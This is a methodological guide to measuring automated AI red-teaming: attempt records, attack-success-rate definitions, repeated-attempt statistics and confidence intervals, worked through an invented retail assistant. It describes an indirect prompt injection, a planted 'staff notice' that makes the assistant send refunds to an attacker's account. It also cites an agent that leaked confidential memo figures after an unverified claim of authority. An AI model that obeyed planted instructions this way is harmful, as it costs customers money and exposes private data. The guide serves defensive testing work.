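# Metrics for running an automated AI red-teaming programme

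## What an automated red-teaming programme does and what it must record

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, traces the term to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer-security specialists later adopted it for teams that try to break or misuse technology so that others can fix it. The term broadened further with large language models, and Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* applies it to many kinds of probing and testing, by ordinary users as well as by people who think like attackers. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field still has no agreement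 on its scope or on how to assess it, so a team starting a programme has to write down its own definitions.

In an automated programme, software attacks the system being tested. The inputs come from a stored library of attacks or from a language model that writes new ones. A harness (the software and test environment around the system) delivers them and records what happens, and an automated judge labels each result a success or a failure for the attacker. The team can repeat these tests every night or before every release, which is useful because changes to the system can open weaknesses that were absent at the first test. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* lists such changes, including model updates, new tools, edited prompts and changes in the documents an assistant draws on. It suggests testing high-risk agents quarterly and the rest every six months,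 with extra runs after significant changes. Engineers can test far more often with RAMPART, a framework described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, which runs adversarial tests on every code change.

### Discovery and measurement

Some red teaming measures the rate at which a known kind of attack works, and some looks for weaknesses that nobody knew about, which doesn't produce a rate.

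A tester looking for new failures changes approach after each refusal, follows up near misses and often stops at the first success. If 3 of that tester's 60 tries work, the 5% success rate mostly reflects how the tester spent the session. The tester has shown that the failure can happen, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an "existence proof". Microsoft's planning guide warns against treating such examples as a metric for how pervasive a harm is. A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what the team finds, and that a lack of identified risks does not imply low risk.

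Before a measurement run starts, the team fixes the goals, the attacks, the number of attempts, the system settings and the rule for success. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example from Microsoft, in which testers probed an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling by hand the genders of the people in the pictures. Because the prompt and the number of repeats were fixed, the share of men among the "bosses" describes the generator's behaviour under that prompt.

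The attack may still adapt as it runs. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Promptfoo, a common red-teaming tool, which rewrote its messages after each reply, up to a limit of ten messages in one scenario and five in another. The paper reports one run of each scenario, which is too few to calculate a success rate. Several hundred runs would be enough, but the rate would apply only to that attacker with that message limit.

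*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers decide beforehand whether they want to illustrate a few vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. Only the last aim requires a rate. Microsoft divides the work in a similar way. Ray describes how its red team passes an issue to a separate measurement team, and other groups then deal with it. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) applies the same split to the company's tools. The older framework, PyRIT, is for security researchers looking for problems once a system exists, and RAMPART is for engineers who write tests while they build the system.

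A nightly programme is mostly for measurement. It still needs people, or a more exploratory attacker, to supply new goals, because a fixed set of tests covers only the harms its makers thought of.

### A running example

The example here is a retailer's customer-service assistant with three tools, which let it send email, issue refunds and search a collection of company documents. The assistant and all figures about it are invented.

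One slice of its nightly test, meaning a subset that the team reports separately, covers malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a document, without ever talking to the assistant, and hopes that the search tool will return it and the assistant will obey. The slice has 40 attack goals, each a specific violation that the tester tries to bring about, and the harness makes 10 attempts at each. The judge marks 48 of the 400 attempts as successful, or 12%. The share of goals reached at least once may be quite different.

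### One attempt, from goal to retest

One example of a goal is getting a refund paid to an account that does not belong to the customer. The goal comes from the policy, the written rules on what the assistant may and may not do, which here permit refunds only to the original means of payment. Zhou and colleagues also build their test scenarios by starting from a security policy and deriving a concrete violation from it. They leave the method of attack open so that different attackers can pursue the same goal.

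For the attack, the harness adds a line to a returns guide. The line is worded as a notice to staff and gives a new account number for refunds on a certain order. The harness then sends the assistant a harmless customer question about returns. The attempt can fail because the search tool doesn't return the altered guide or because the run times out, but neither is evidence that the assistant resisted the attack. Zhou and colleagues record execution failures separately from completed attacks that produced no violation, and a nightly programme should do the same. If 50 of the 400 planted documents had never reached the assistant, the success rate among delivered attacks would be 48 out of 350, or 13.7%.

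The target is the whole assistant: model, system prompt, filters, document search and tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that results from testing a model alone may not apply to the product built around it, and that attacks that ignore the product's ordinary software will probably miss important weaknesses. In this attack, the assistant reads the guide, treats the notice as an instruction and calls the refund tool with the attacker's account number. The refund is a mock effect because the tool is a simulation that stores the request and moves no money.

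Next, the judge labels the attempt. For a refund, a simple rule may be enough. In a shop scenario, Zhou and colleagues check whether any payment was newly marked as refunded during a task that authorised no refunds. They store the attacking tool's own verdict separately from this check, because an assistant's reply can describe an action it never took or omit one it did.

In one of their cases, an office assistant refused three times to fetch figures from a confidential memo for an ordinary member of staff. In the fourth message the attacker claimed that a project lead had given permission, and the assistant accepted this with no recorded check. In the fifth the attacker told it to ask the private agent that held the memo, and the assistant did so, then posted the figures to the group. "Success" is the correct label for this attack, but only the full trace shows the part an engineer can repair,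 which is an unverified claim of authority followed by a message between two agents.

A person then reviews some of the judge's labels, including both failures and successes. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation for a commercial automated scanning product, warns that the product's model-based scoring can produce false positives and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them. Until a person has done this review, the 12% in the example is based only on the judge's labels.

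The reviewer groups confirmed successes that share a cause into one finding and gives it a severity and an owner. Many of the 48 may belong together, because the same weakness can let an attacker redirect a refund, email a customer's address to a stranger or cancel an order. The write-up can use the headings from Bullwinkel and colleagues, which are system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. Here the actor is an outsider who can edit a document, the weakness is that the assistant does not separate instructions from data, and the impact is lost money.

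At Microsoft, the red team identifies the risk and product teams build the fix. In the example, they might require the refund account to match the order before the tool will run. The original attack then becomes a regression case, a test that the harness reruns after every change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing this for every attack a team discovers, and releasing a new version only after it passes the full set. The retest has to cover more than the repaired case because mitigations can introduce risks of their own, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out.

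### What people need the numbers for

The attack success rate (ASR) of a slice estimates how often that kind of attack works, and is reported with an uncertainty interval. The person who approves a release needs this estimate, as does the product team when deciding what to repair. Its accuracy depends on the labels, so whoever runs the programme also tracks how often the judge and the human reviewers disagree.

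Analysts comparing months check for drift (a change in the target, policy, attack data or judge that alters the reported numbers) to tell whether the assistant became safer or the test became easier. Security engineers look at egress (network traffic leaving the test environment) and mock effects, which show what the assistant did or tried to do beyond its written reply. Managers compare the age of open findings with the service level, which is the time allowed for a repair. Release engineers use the regression pass rate to check whether earlier fixes still work.

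Suppose the attack success rate for the example slice falls from 12% to 6% over a month. The refund check may have worked, but a chart would show the same drop if the vendor had updated the model, somebody had relaxed the policy, the attacks had become outdated, or a new judge was missing successes that the old one caught. To tell these causes apart, an analyst has to know which version of each component was used in each attempt.

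### The attempt record

The harness should therefore write a complete record for every attempt, failures included.

| Field | What to store for the refund attempt |
|---|---|
| Goal | Identifier and wording of the goal, and the slice it belongs to |
| Attack and its version | The exact planted text, the technique, and the attacking model if one wrote the text |
| Target version and settings | Model, system prompt, filters, document index, tool definitions, temperature and length limits |
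| Policy version | The refund rules in force that night |
| Judge version and score | The rule, or the judge model and its prompt; the raw score and the label; any later human label beside them |
| Harness version | Code revision, package versions and the behaviour of the simulated tools |
| Full output | Every message, uncut, including intermediate ones |
| Tool calls | Each call in order, with its arguments and the result it returned |
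| Network events | Destination, time, size, and whether the environment blocked the connection |
| Time | Start and end |

Two additions to the record take almost no effort. A status field separates completed attempts from errors, time-outs and attacks that never reached the target. A unique identifier links a finding to its attempts, its fix and its regression case. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), regulated organisations will need this kind of traceability.

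Existing software covers most of this. *inspect_ai.log* documents the log format of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. An Inspect log holds the task version, the model and its generation settings, the code commit with a flag for uncommitted changes, package versions, scorers, messages, events, errors and times. If someone edits a score, the log can record who changed it, when and why. The format has no dedicated field for the version of the written policy, so a red team must add it as free-form metadata. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests to the model only for the first few calls and for errors, so a team that wants them for every attempt has to switch that on.

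Microsoft's planning guide advises limiting how much human testers write down, so as not to overwhelm them. That advice suits manual recording, but an automated harness can store everything, though this uses more disk space.

Storing too little data is a bigger problem. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two methods for getting round a model's safety training, which had measured success differently for each method. To see how much of the gap in success rates came from this difference, they needed the result for each prompt, setting and repeat, but the logged data was not detailed enough. So they ran new experiments with 100 prompts, 49 settings for the randomness of the model's output and 49 responses for each pairing of prompt and setting, or about 240,000 responses per model. They warn that such problems are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless the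 original data is very detailed.

They could at least rerun the experiment, because the model was Llama 2, whose weights Meta has released. The retailer may not be able to, because its vendor may have withdrawn the old model. Its document index has also changed since March, and a rerun would produce new random outputs rather than the ones the judge scored. The team can apply a new judge or a new policy to old attempts in an afternoon if it has stored the full outputs. If it recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, it can never find out whether that night's 48 successes would still count as successes today. The same problem arises if the tool calls are missing and the policy depends on whether an email was really sent.

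One good reason to keep less is that the records contain harmful text and sometimes working attacks. Microsoft's scanning product redacts the adversarial inputs from the results of its cloud runs so that developers and other staff don't have to read them. That is sensible for a dashboard, but the red team cannot reproduce a finding without the exact attack. The team should keep the unredacted record in a store that few people can open, and check before the first run that its tools allow this.

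## Deciding what counts as an attack success

The 12% in the retailer's slice is a share of attempts, 48 out of 400. The same 400 results support several other percentages that people also call the attack success rate. Suppose that, with 10 attempts at each of the 40 goals, attacks succeeded 9 times on each of two goals, 6 times on each of two more, 3 times on each of four, and once on each of six. Every attempt at the other 26 goals failed.

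| Quantity | How to calculate it | Value in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt ASR | Successful attempts divided by completed attempts | 48 of 400, or 12% |
| Per-goal ASR with one try | Goals whose first attempt succeeded, divided by all goals | 5 of 40, or 12.5% |
| Per-goal ASR within k tries | Goals with at least one success in k attempts, divided by all goals | 14 of 40, or 35%, for k = 10 |

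Per-attempt ASR and one-try ASR estimate the same quantity if every goal gets the same number of attempts. The success rate within k tries, often written ASR@k, shows what share of the goals a persistent attacker would achieve.

Many attack tools stop working on a goal as soon as they succeed, which distorts the per-attempt rate because the easiest goals each contribute only one success. With early stopping, the harness would have made about 310 attempts in this slice and recorded 14 successes, a per-attempt rate of 4.5%. The per-goal rate within ten tries would still be 35%, so a harness that stops early should report that rate instead.

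Palo Alto Networks' *Reports*, part of the documentation for a commercial automated red-teaming service, describes running each attack prompt several times and counting it as one success if any attempt succeeds. This measures success within k tries, so more repeats would raise the rate even if the target stayed the same. The service leaves errors out of the calculation and counts a multi-turn conversation once, by its final attempt.

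*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule. It counts a prompt only if it meets a stricter threshold for repeated success, which excludes lucky successes. If the retailer required 9 successes in 10, its rate would be 2 goals out of 40, or 5%. This rule is useful for picking attacks reliable enough to become regression cases, but it is a poor guide to exposure because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

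### How repeated attempts add up

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success and an attacker makes k = 50 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. That chance is 18% for 10 attempts and 98% for 200. A nightly chart that shows only the 2% rate can therefore make the risk from an attacker who retries look smaller than it is.

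The formula works for a single goal but is inaccurate when p is an average over goals. With the slice's average of 12% and k = 10, it gives 72%, about twice the true 35%. Most of the successes come from a few weak goals, where extra tries add little, and the average doesn't show how many goals have success rates close to zero.

The same thing happened in a test that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, first published in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes planting instructions for five malicious tasks in data that an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula predicts almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than the average suggests. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread among individual attacks in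 *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times against GPT-4o. The success rates clustered near zero, with another group of attacks that worked much more often.

It is safer to work out the chance for each goal and then take the average. If a goal had c successes in n attempts, a good estimate of its chance within k tries (for k no larger than n) is

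1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include no success. For a goal with 3 successes in 10 and k = 5, it is 21/252, so the estimate is 92%. The average over the retailer's 40 goals is 27%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this estimator and shows in simulations that putting a goal's observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased answer. Here the simpler formula would give 24%.

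### Estimating success beyond the attempts made

Ten attempts per goal cannot directly show what would happen after 100. Applying the simple formula to each goal doesn't help, because a goal with no successes gets an estimated p of zero, so the slice would remain at 35% however large k becomes.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume instead that success probabilities vary from goal to goal along a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. A goal that has never succeeded can then still have a small chance of doing so. They fit the curve to the success counts and extrapolate from the observed rate at n attempts to a larger number N:

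ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Success grows more slowly with extra attempts when α is smaller. Fitting the curve to the retailer's counts gives an α of about 0.16, so the attacker would reach about 55% of the goals within 100 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the goal-by-goal formula. The retailer has much less data. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 requests, their average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

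A more serious problem for the retailer is that this curve gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% with enough attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports data that a single Beta curve could not fit, and adds to its model a share of goals that never succeed. In a product with ordinary software checks, some goals are impossible. If the refund tool rejects any account that doesn't match the order, more attempts won't help. The 55% may therefore be too high. It is good enough to justify a longer test before a release, but the team shouldn't publish it as a measured rate.

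### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory from the social sciences to determine when comparing two success rates is meaningful. They start with the estimand, the quantity that a measured rate is supposed to estimate. For the retailer, it might be the share of possible refund violations that an attacker could cause within ten tries by planting a document. To define it, the team needs a success criterion, a population of goals that the test goals represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can change. Chouldechova and colleagues call this combination a probabilistic threat model. The team also needs a rule for combining attempts into a result for each goal.

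A comparison then has to meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial would lack it if researchers compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and larger samples would not fix this. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures its estimand. Goals that are not violations reduce validity, as do judge errors, which a later section covers.

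One published comparison, when re-examined, failed on coherence because it gave one method far more tries than the other. It reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat for a method called Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to a request. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings for the randomness of the output, or 392 tries per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising response. GCG had one try. With 392 independent tries, a method that works on 1% of tries would reach its goal at least once 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two rates.

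In their experiments, the one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings, but the rate within 49 tries rose with temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Higher temperatures spread the successes over more goals without changing the average much. For example, if attacks always succeed on two of ten goals and never on the other eight, the success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. If attacks instead have a 20% chance of success on each try at every goal, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the rate within 49 tries is nearly 100%.

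Repeating a request can also produce a high score without any attack technique. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, with about 50 tries. The two figures come from different judges, so the gap between them means little. The original study's baseline of 31% came from a single try, so it is the wrong comparison for an attack that had many.

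Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 unmodified requests when each was tried once, but with half of them within 100 tries, according to a judge model that looked for specific and convincing answers. Both results show that a baseline needs the same number of tries (k) as the attack, though neither shows how well current models resist attacks, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

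The retailer can run two baselines. It can ask the same customer questions with a clean returns guide, which would show which refunds the assistant gets wrong even without an attack. It can also plant the instruction in plain words, to see how much disguising it as a staff notice helps the attack.

### Checking that the goals are violations

Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten requests labelled "political activities" in the set of 160 with the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. Complying with one request would clearly have violated the policy. Seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

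Many of the ten requests asked whether the model could do something. For example, one began "Can you generate a set of policy proposals", and Llama 3 replied by asking for more information. A judge that counts any cooperative answer as an attack success would count this reply, even though it contained nothing the policy prohibits.

A goal such as "Can you send my refund to another account?" would cause the same problem for the retailer, because the assistant could reply "Yes, I can help with that" without moving any money. A better goal describes an event, such as the refund tool receiving an account number that isn't on the order. Before the first run, someone who knows the policy should label every goal as a clear violation, borderline or acceptable, and remove the acceptable ones. Borderline goals usually mean the policy is unclear, so its owner should decide whether they count as violations.

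Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends running the goals once with no attack, and treats a high success rate in that run as a sign of bad labels or a badly matched scoring rule. This check is easy to run, but a high rate may also mean that the target is weak. Reading a dozen of the transcripts will usually show which explanation is right.

Valid goals can still differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare some benchmarks to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If the refund slice has a higher attack success rate than the privacy slice, its goals may just be easier.

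### Writing the success rule

People can agree on an attack's goal and still disagree about whether a response achieves it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated judges on identical responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 3 as safer and another rated Llama 2 as safer, while a human annotator's labels gave similar rates of 5.0% for Llama 3 and 4.2% for Llama 2.

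Some of this was error by the judges, but some came from different ideas of success. A judge can ask whether the model did what the attacker requested, or whether the output could cause harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates that would deceive nobody. It had followed the instruction without producing anything dangerous, and the judges disagreed about it. Wan and colleagues made the rule depend on the request. For weapons or hacking, giving steps counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

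The weakest rule in common use counts every response that contains no refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tried attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time under the refusal rule and 2.7% under their judge model. Of the 50 final responses they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

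Success is easier to define for attacks on agents because the rule can refer to the agent's actions. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which tests systems that analyse databases, sets a separate threshold for each type of attack goal. A hijacking attack succeeds if it causes any unauthorised effect, and an attack meant to waste resources succeeds if the request uses more than five times the tokens or time of a normal one.

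Even when the refund goal is written as a tool call, the retailer's team has to decide in advance how to score some awkward cases. The tool might reject the call, or the assistant might first ask the customer to confirm the new account. The team could reasonably count a rejected call as a success against the model and record separately that no refund went through, since the model failed but another part of the target stopped the refund. Writing the choice down matters more than which choice the team makes, because the judge and the human reviewers need to apply the same rule.

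### Choosing k and fixing the budget

k should match the number of attempts a real attacker could make. CAISI recommends testing repeated attempts where an attacker can make them without much effort or expense. For an attack through the chat window, suppose the retailer locks an account after five refused refund requests and an attacker could realistically open 20 accounts. The attacker would then have 100 attempts, so k should be 100.

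A planted document is different because the attacker does the work once and each customer question that retrieves the document is a new attempt. If 200 customers a day ask about returns and staff take two days to notice the altered guide, the attacker gets about 400 attempts. If the nightly run only has room for 10, the report should give the result for 10 attempts alongside the expected exposure of about 400.

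A very large k can hide differences between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, so a measure of whether anyone ever got through would give all 13 the same score, even though the number of successful attacks people found differed sharply between models. Reporting success rates at several values of k avoids this problem. For the retailer's slice, the rates would be 12% with one try, 27% within five and 35% within ten.

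The attack budget covers more than k. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one response per goal. A rewriting attack scored 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five responses and the rewriting attack only one search of five rounds, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. Part of the change came from the number of responses and part from the loss of the parallel searches, but the experiment could not separate the two effects. Feng and colleagues found a case where the number of attempts alone reversed a ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

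Before a run, the team therefore has to fix the target's settings and the attack budget, which includes the number of attempts, the messages allowed per attempt, the number of parallel searches, whether the attacker learns from earlier failures, and the rule for stopping.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that attack success changes differently with the number of attempts (k) for near-identical repeats, independent variations and adaptive attacks, so a result at k = 10 means little without a description of the attacker. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) limits the number of strategies and the turns per strategy, then measures how soon the first success occurs within those limits.

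That timing is worth keeping because the ordinary success rate counts a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes. The paper proposes a combined score that discounts successes that took more steps. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to report success, cost and severity separately, since a single score can hide what each contributes. Separate figures suit a nightly programme better, because an engineer who sees a combined score fall can't tell whether fewer attacks worked or the same attacks took longer. The median number of attempts to first success, which Promptfoo suggests reporting, is easy to understand without a formula.

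### Keeping severity separate

The five tasks in CAISI's hijacking test ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, which gives each task equal weight regardless of the harm it would cause. The data-theft task rarely succeeded, but CAISI argued that it still deserved serious attention because of the damage it would do. Running a malicious script was also damaging, and it often succeeded.

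Suppose 12 of the retailer's 40 goals would lose money and the other 28 would only make the assistant send an unwanted but harmless email. The attacker reaches 2 of the 12 and 12 of the 28, which gives the overall 35%. A fix that stops six of the harmless emails lowers the rate to 20% but saves no money. Weighting the goals would make this easier to see, but someone would have to decide how many emails equal one lost refund, and the result would no longer be a rate that anyone could check by counting. Palo Alto Networks' reports include the success rate, a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the number and severity of successful attacks, and a breakdown by severity, which is the part worth copying.

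### Stating the result in one sentence

A usable statement of an ASR fits this template, with severity in a column beside it:

> On [date], [attack and version] reached [x of n] goals in [slice] ([percentage, interval]) against [target version], compared with [baseline result] without the attack. A goal counted as reached if at least one of [k] completed attempts [met the success rule] according to [judge version].

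For the retailer it might read:

> On 3 March, planted-document attacks from library version 7 reached 14 of the 40 goals in the document-injection slice against assistant build 212 (35%, 95% interval 22% to 50%). A goal counted as reached if at least one of 10 completed attempts led to a tool call that the policy forbids, according to judge version 3. When the documents were clean, the count was 1 of 40.

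## Reporting attack success by slice, with intervals

The retailer's 12% covers only hidden instructions in documents, one slice of its nightly run. A slice is useful when a bad result points to something someone can fix. A team can divide its tests in five ways.

| Divide by | Slices for the retailer | What a high rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost money, leaked address, unwanted email | Which damage to prevent first |
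| Technique | Hidden instruction, role-play, false claim of authority | Which defence is weak |
| Language | English, Spanish, Polish | Filters or training that work in only some languages |
| Tool | Email, refunds, document search | Which software check is missing |
| User group | Guest, signed-in customer, staff | Permissions that are too broad |

Each attempt should carry a label for every row of this table. A Spanish document that asks for a refund then counts once in the results by language and once in the results by tool. Reporting every combination is rarely possible. Five harms, six techniques, four languages, three tools and three user groups would make 1,080 slices, and most teams have fewer goals than that. It is better to report each division separately and add a few combinations that somebody already has reason to worry about. If an analyst picks the combinations after seeing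 the results, the worst results will be partly due to chance.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red teaming as a measurement problem, recommends writing a test specification that sets a minimum number of tests for each category. It also recommends including harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly robust. The retailer can add a slice of ordinary refund questions and report how often the assistant wrongly refuses them.

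### How a pooled rate misleads

Suppose the English part of the retailer's run has 400 attempts with hidden instructions, of which 48 succeed, and 1,600 direct requests in the chat window, of which 32 succeed. The success rates for the two slices are 12% and 2%. The pooled rate is 80 out of 2,000, or 4%, which looks acceptable, but a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that hidden instructions succeed six times as often as direct requests.

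The pooled rate also depends on the mix of tests. If the team writes more document attacks, so that next month's run has 1,000 attempts of each kind, the same slice rates would produce 140 successes and a pooled rate of 7%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The pooled rate can even rise while the rate in every slice falls. If the slice rates fell to 10% and 1.5% in the new mix, there would be 115 successes and a pooled rate of 5.75%, up from 4% the month before.

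If managers want a single figure, the team can calculate it from fixed weights:

overall rate = sum over slices of (weight × slice rate)

With weights of 20% for documents and 80% for chat, the overall rate stays at 4% when only the mix changes, and falls to 3.2% when both slices improve. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes its weights from an operational profile, an estimate of how often people will use the system for each kind of task. Nobody has a dependable profile of future attackers, so a red team's weights are a judgement, and the report should print them. Equal weights are another option. *Fig* (2026), which tests for six kinds of unwanted behaviour in groups of AI agents, averages the rate for each behaviour and weights all six equally.

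### The Wilson interval

The attack success rate for a slice is estimated from a limited number of attempts, so it needs an interval. If the whole test were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula most people learn is the normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended standard errors of this kind at a time when most language-model evaluations had no error bars.

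The normal approximation works badly for small samples and for success rates near zero, and most slices of a red-team run have both. With 1 success in 20 attempts, it gives an interval of −4.6% to 14.6%, and with no successes, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates to see how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval (Wilson, 1927).

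Wilson's method keeps every rate p that is compatible with the observed one. The endpoints are the two solutions of

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 48 successes in 400, p̂ is 0.12. The first two terms add up to 0.1248, the part after the ± sign is 0.0322, and the divisor is 1.0096, so the Wilson interval is 9.2% to 15.6%. The normal approximation gives 8.8% to 15.2%, so the choice of method hardly matters at this sample size. For 1 success in 20, Wilson gives 0.9% to 23.6%, which is wide but contains no impossible rates.

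Small slices produce wide intervals whatever the method. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested healthcare agents with 20 attacks for each combination of model and attack type. At that sample size, a 20% success rate had an interval of roughly 8% to 42%, so the paper treats its per-model results as indicative only.

The interval covers chance variation in the results but not mistakes by the judge, which can be larger. Measuring those mistakes requires human labels.

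### Ten attempts at one goal are not ten separate tests

The Wilson interval above assumes 400 independent attempts, but the retailer made ten attempts at each of 40 goals. Nine of the ten attempts succeeded for each of two goals, and none succeeded for 26 others. After the first few attempts at a goal, further attempts add little information about the success rate on other goals.

The usual correction starts with the within-goal correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals, and 1 if all attempts at a goal have the same outcome. With m attempts per goal, the design effect is

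1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose we estimate from earlier runs that ρ is about 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 attempts give about as much information as 108 independent ones. Using 108 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to 7.1% to 19.5%.

A team can estimate ρ from its own results. Let B be m times the variance of the goals' success rates, and W the average variance of the results within a goal. Then

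ρ = (B − W) ÷ (B + (m − 1) × W)

For the retailer's counts, B is 0.56 and W is 0.057, so ρ is 0.47 and the interval would be 6.5% to 21.2%. The estimate of ρ is unstable, because leaving out the two weakest goals would lower it to 0.26. An estimate from several runs or slices is more dependable than one from 40 goals, and the report should state which value it used.

When goals have unequal numbers of attempts, m is the sum of the squared counts divided by their total, not the ordinary average. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) analyses 141 successful attacks from nine test configurations, some contributing 30 and others only one. The ordinary average is 15.67, but m is 26.29. The number of configurations had been planned as if every trial were independent, and the paper reports that the design could never have met its preset target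 of an upper bound of 20% or less.

Goals can also resemble one another. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test writers often generate many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. If the retailer's 40 goals were eight requests, each worded five ways, the request would be the right unit for the calculation. An adaptive attack counts as one trial however many messages it uses, because each message depends on the reply to the last.

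Kaur also calls the effective sample size a first approximation. It is usually not a whole number, but some exact methods, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, require a whole number of independent trials. When an important decision depends on the figure, a beta-binomial model, which uses the Beta curve from the previous section, is better because it accounts for the clustering directly.

### Resampling whole goals

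The goal-level bootstrap accounts for the correlation between attempts at the same goal without needing a formula. A program draws 40 goals at random from the retailer's 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten attempts at each goal it draws. It calculates the set's success rate and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates are the ends of the 95% interval.

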